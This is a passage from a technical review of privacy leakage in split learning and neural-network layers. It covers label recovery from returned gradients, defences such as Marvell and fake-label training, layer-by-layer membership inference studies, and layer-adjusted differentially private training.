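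The company can add random noise to the gradients before returning them. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST, noise cut ExPLoit's label recovery by 77% and test accuracy by only 4%. On CIFAR-10, noise that cut label recovery by 79% also cut test accuracy by 38%, because the lower layers could no longer learn good features.

The direction of the noise matters as well as the amount. Li and colleagues added noise equally in all directions to the gradients of the skin cancer network, which had 1,600 entries each. The noise had an expected squared length more than 20 times that of the longest gradient in the batch, but the leak AUC for direction was still above 0.9. This is because noise of this size, spread over 1,600 directions, has a standard deviation in each direction of only about 11% of the longest gradient's length (√(20/1,600)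 ≈ 0.11), which is too little to hide which way the gradient points.

Their own defence, Marvell, concentrates the noise along the line between the average positive gradient and the average negative one. At a strong setting, it brought the leak AUC close to 0.5 on the skin cancer photographs, and at nearly every level of leakage it preserved more accuracy than evenly spread noise. It was designed for two classes and assumes that the gradients of each class follow a bell curve.

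General-purpose defences did poorly in Liu and Lyu's tests. Training the upper layers with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, protected the labels only when it also ruined the classifier. Zeroing as much as 90% of the gradient's entries made no real difference.

*Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the labels instead. The company randomly divides each real class into several fake ones, trains the network to predict those, and adds up the fake classes' scores to get its real predictions. It also rescales all gradients in a batch to the same length and adds noise to the labels. On Avazu, another advertising dataset, this method lowered the AUC of four attacks by about 0.45. It gave better protection than Marvell, which needs a lot of extra computation.

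The gradients still carry the fake labels. The defence works only if the platform doesn't find out which fake classes belong together, so the company has to keep even the number of fake classes secret.

### Which layers reveal who was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular example was in a model's training data. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing is right 50% of the time. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines the leak as what a model reveals about its training examples beyond what models trained on other data from the same population would reveal. This definition covers learning that a company used a particular person's record, but not learning what buyers generally watch.

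Their main layer-by-layer test used AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100. They trained a membership classifier on 25,000 of AlexNet's 50,000 training images and some images the network had not seen, then tested it on other images. The classifier received either one layer's activations or the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. Computing this gradient requires the model and the example's true label, so it differs from the gradient that the company returns in split learning.

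| Layer | Accuracy from activations, % | Accuracy from gradients, % |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Second to last | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Third to last | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Fourth to last | not reported | 72.6 |
| These layers combined | 74.6 | 75.15 |

The last layer reveals the most about the training data, though it is less than 2 points ahead of the third to last. According to Nasr and colleagues, later layers reveal more because they extract complex features and have more capacity to store unnecessary details of the training set, while early layers extract simple features that work equally well on new images.

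Gradients made little difference to identifying AlexNet's training examples. For DenseNet, a more accurate network, they raised the accuracy of identification from 54.5% with predictions alone to 74.3%. Training pushes the gradient on each training example towards zero, so an unusually small gradient suggests that the example was in the training set.

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, found a much sharper rise at the end of the network. On a dataset of shopping records, attack accuracy rose from 55.12% using the second-to-last layer's output to 90.10% using the last layer's. On MNIST, it rose from 50.81% to 64.49%. They trained the networks on reduced datasets to make them vulnerable, so typical figures would be lower.

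The second-to-last layer holds at least as much information about membership as the last layer, by the data processing inequality. Anyone who has the second-to-last layer's activations and the last layer's weights can compute the output and also reach 90.10%. Sharing the earlier activations is therefore safer only while the recipient cannot obtain or imitate the later layers.

Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, found that layers throughout a network leak information about whether an example was in the training set. Their attack, tested on small convnets, assumed no knowledge of the training set. For each layer, they compared how the rest of the network uses the layer's features with how a replacement trained on other data uses them. Combining the layers beat the best single layer on every image dataset. On MNIST, the combination's advantage over guessing was larger than the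 sum of the single layers' advantages.

Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing by combining layers. The two studies used different networks and also measured different things. A layer's activations can look much the same for members and non-members even when the network relies on different activations for each group. So finding that the last layer leaks most doesn't show that the early layers are safe.

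### Is class separation responsible?

A feature that separates dogs from cats in general responds the same way to new dogs as to dogs in the training set, so it cannot show which dogs the network was trained on. Only features that fit the particular training sample can show this. Leino and Fredrikson describe a face recognition network whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The network identified Blair by his face in new photographs, but by the background in that one.

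They also derive the best possible membership test for a simple case. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve within each class, with standard deviation σ. Its mean for one class is μ in the population and μ̂ in the training sample. If half the candidates are members, the log odds that an example of this class with value x is a member are

(μ̂ − μ)x / σ² + (μ² − μ̂²) / 2σ².

Suppose dogs have a mean of 5 in the population and 5.4 in the training sample, with σ = 1. For a dog with a value of 7, the log odds of membership are 0.4 × 7 − 2.08 = 0.72, which is a 67% probability. For a dog at 5.2, halfway between the two means, the probability is 50%. The cats' mean does not appear in the formula, so moving the cats further away would make the classes much easier to separate without changing how hard it is to infer membership.

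An experiment with artificial data, in which the classes were perfectly separable, supports this. The networks classified both training and new examples with 100% accuracy, but Leino and Fredrikson's method still identified members of the training set with 60.5% accuracy when there were 100 training examples. With 400 examples, the method's accuracy fell to 55.0%, because a larger sample's mean is usually closer to the population's.

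Overfitting in this sense can exist without any gap between training and test accuracy. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues found that a ResNet with 1.7 million parameters and a DenseNet with 25.6 million had similar accuracy gaps on CIFAR-100, but the DenseNet leaked much more about its training data.

Class separation and membership risk may still both increase with depth because late layers pull images of the same class together (neural collapse) and can do so more strongly for training images than for new ones. A new image then tends to lie further from its class mean than a training image does. Liu and Lyu's 81% and 26% on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation, but their figures for training and new images were similar on Fashion-MNIST, so such a gap is not inevitable. A layer that grouped both kinds of image equally well could be just as discriminative and reveal less about membership. None of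 these studies compared probe accuracy with membership risk in the same layers, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

### Giving riskier layers more protection

Differential privacy formally limits membership inference. A training procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Ignoring δ, membership inference can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.97% for ε = 8, which guarantees almost no protection.

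The noise may help in practice even when the guarantee is weak, but Leino and Fredrikson found that with ε = 16, their method was nearly as accurate as on an unprotected network. Small values of ε gave better protection but often made the network significantly less accurate.

Differentially private training usually limits the length of each example's gradient and adds equally strong noise in every layer. Meng, Huang and colleagues (*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, 2026) adapt this method to each layer's risk of revealing whether an example was in the training data. They train a stand-in network on public images, train a membership classifier on each of its layers, and record the classifier's error rate. During private training, they shrink the gradients of layers where the error rate was low and enlarge the others, keeping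 the total length within the same limit. The noise does not change, so it obscures more of the signal in the riskier layers.

For example, suppose an early and a late layer start with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and have error rates of 45% and 35%. Multiplying each weight by the square of its layer's error rate, then rescaling so that the squared weights add up to 1, gives 0.78 and 0.63. The late layer now contributes less than the early one. The formal guarantee is unchanged because the limit on total length is the same.

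The table shows the accuracy of membership inference, in per cent, for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8.

| Convolutional layer | No privacy noise | Usual method | Adjusted by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 59.3 |
| 15 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| 17 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

Compared with the usual method, the adjustment lowered the highest risk in any layer by 1.7 to 2.9 points across the four datasets tested. Test accuracy stayed within about 2% of the best alternative. However, the risk in layer 1 rose slightly above its level with no protection. The adjustment makes sense if an attacker can choose the weakest layer, but it increases the risk for a service that shares only early activations.

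Meng and colleagues test each membership classifier on the same examples they used to train it, so part of the estimated risk may come from overfitting, which is easier in wide layers.

Encryption is another way to protect selected layers. Mazzone and colleagues developed a method for several parties to train a network together while keeping the riskiest layer encrypted. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced an attacker's advantage over guessing 17.8-fold, and training ran about four times as fast as with the whole network encrypted.

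### What to measure before sharing a layer

A layer that seems safe to share can reveal labels or training data if the recipient also has any of the following: labelled examples, the weights of neighbouring layers, returned gradients, or activations from other layers. A test of whether sharing is safe should therefore give the attacker everything the real recipient could obtain, including a description of the defence.

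For labels, this means testing activations, gradients and the trained lower layers separately, at the actual cut and at several stages of training. Results for training examples and new examples should appear side by side. A useful baseline is how well the recipient could guess the labels from its own inputs. A recipient who has a photograph of a dog can label it without a network, so the labels in the image datasets are only stand-ins for private ones such as purchases or diagnoses.

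In a membership inference test, the members and non-members must come from the same population. Otherwise, the test may detect a difference between two datasets. The examples used to train the membership classifier must not reappear in its test set. Average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. Leino and Fredrikson argue that confidently identifying even one person is a privacy violation, so the accuracy of the most confident guesses is also worth reporting.

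Finally, the measurement needs to be repeated on several newly trained networks. Mazzone and colleagues trained a network four times to classify the gender of faces, and tested whether each layer's gradients revealed the race of the people in a batch. For the first fully connected layer, accuracy was 53% in one run and almost 100% in another, so a single run could have made that layer look either safe or completely exposed.
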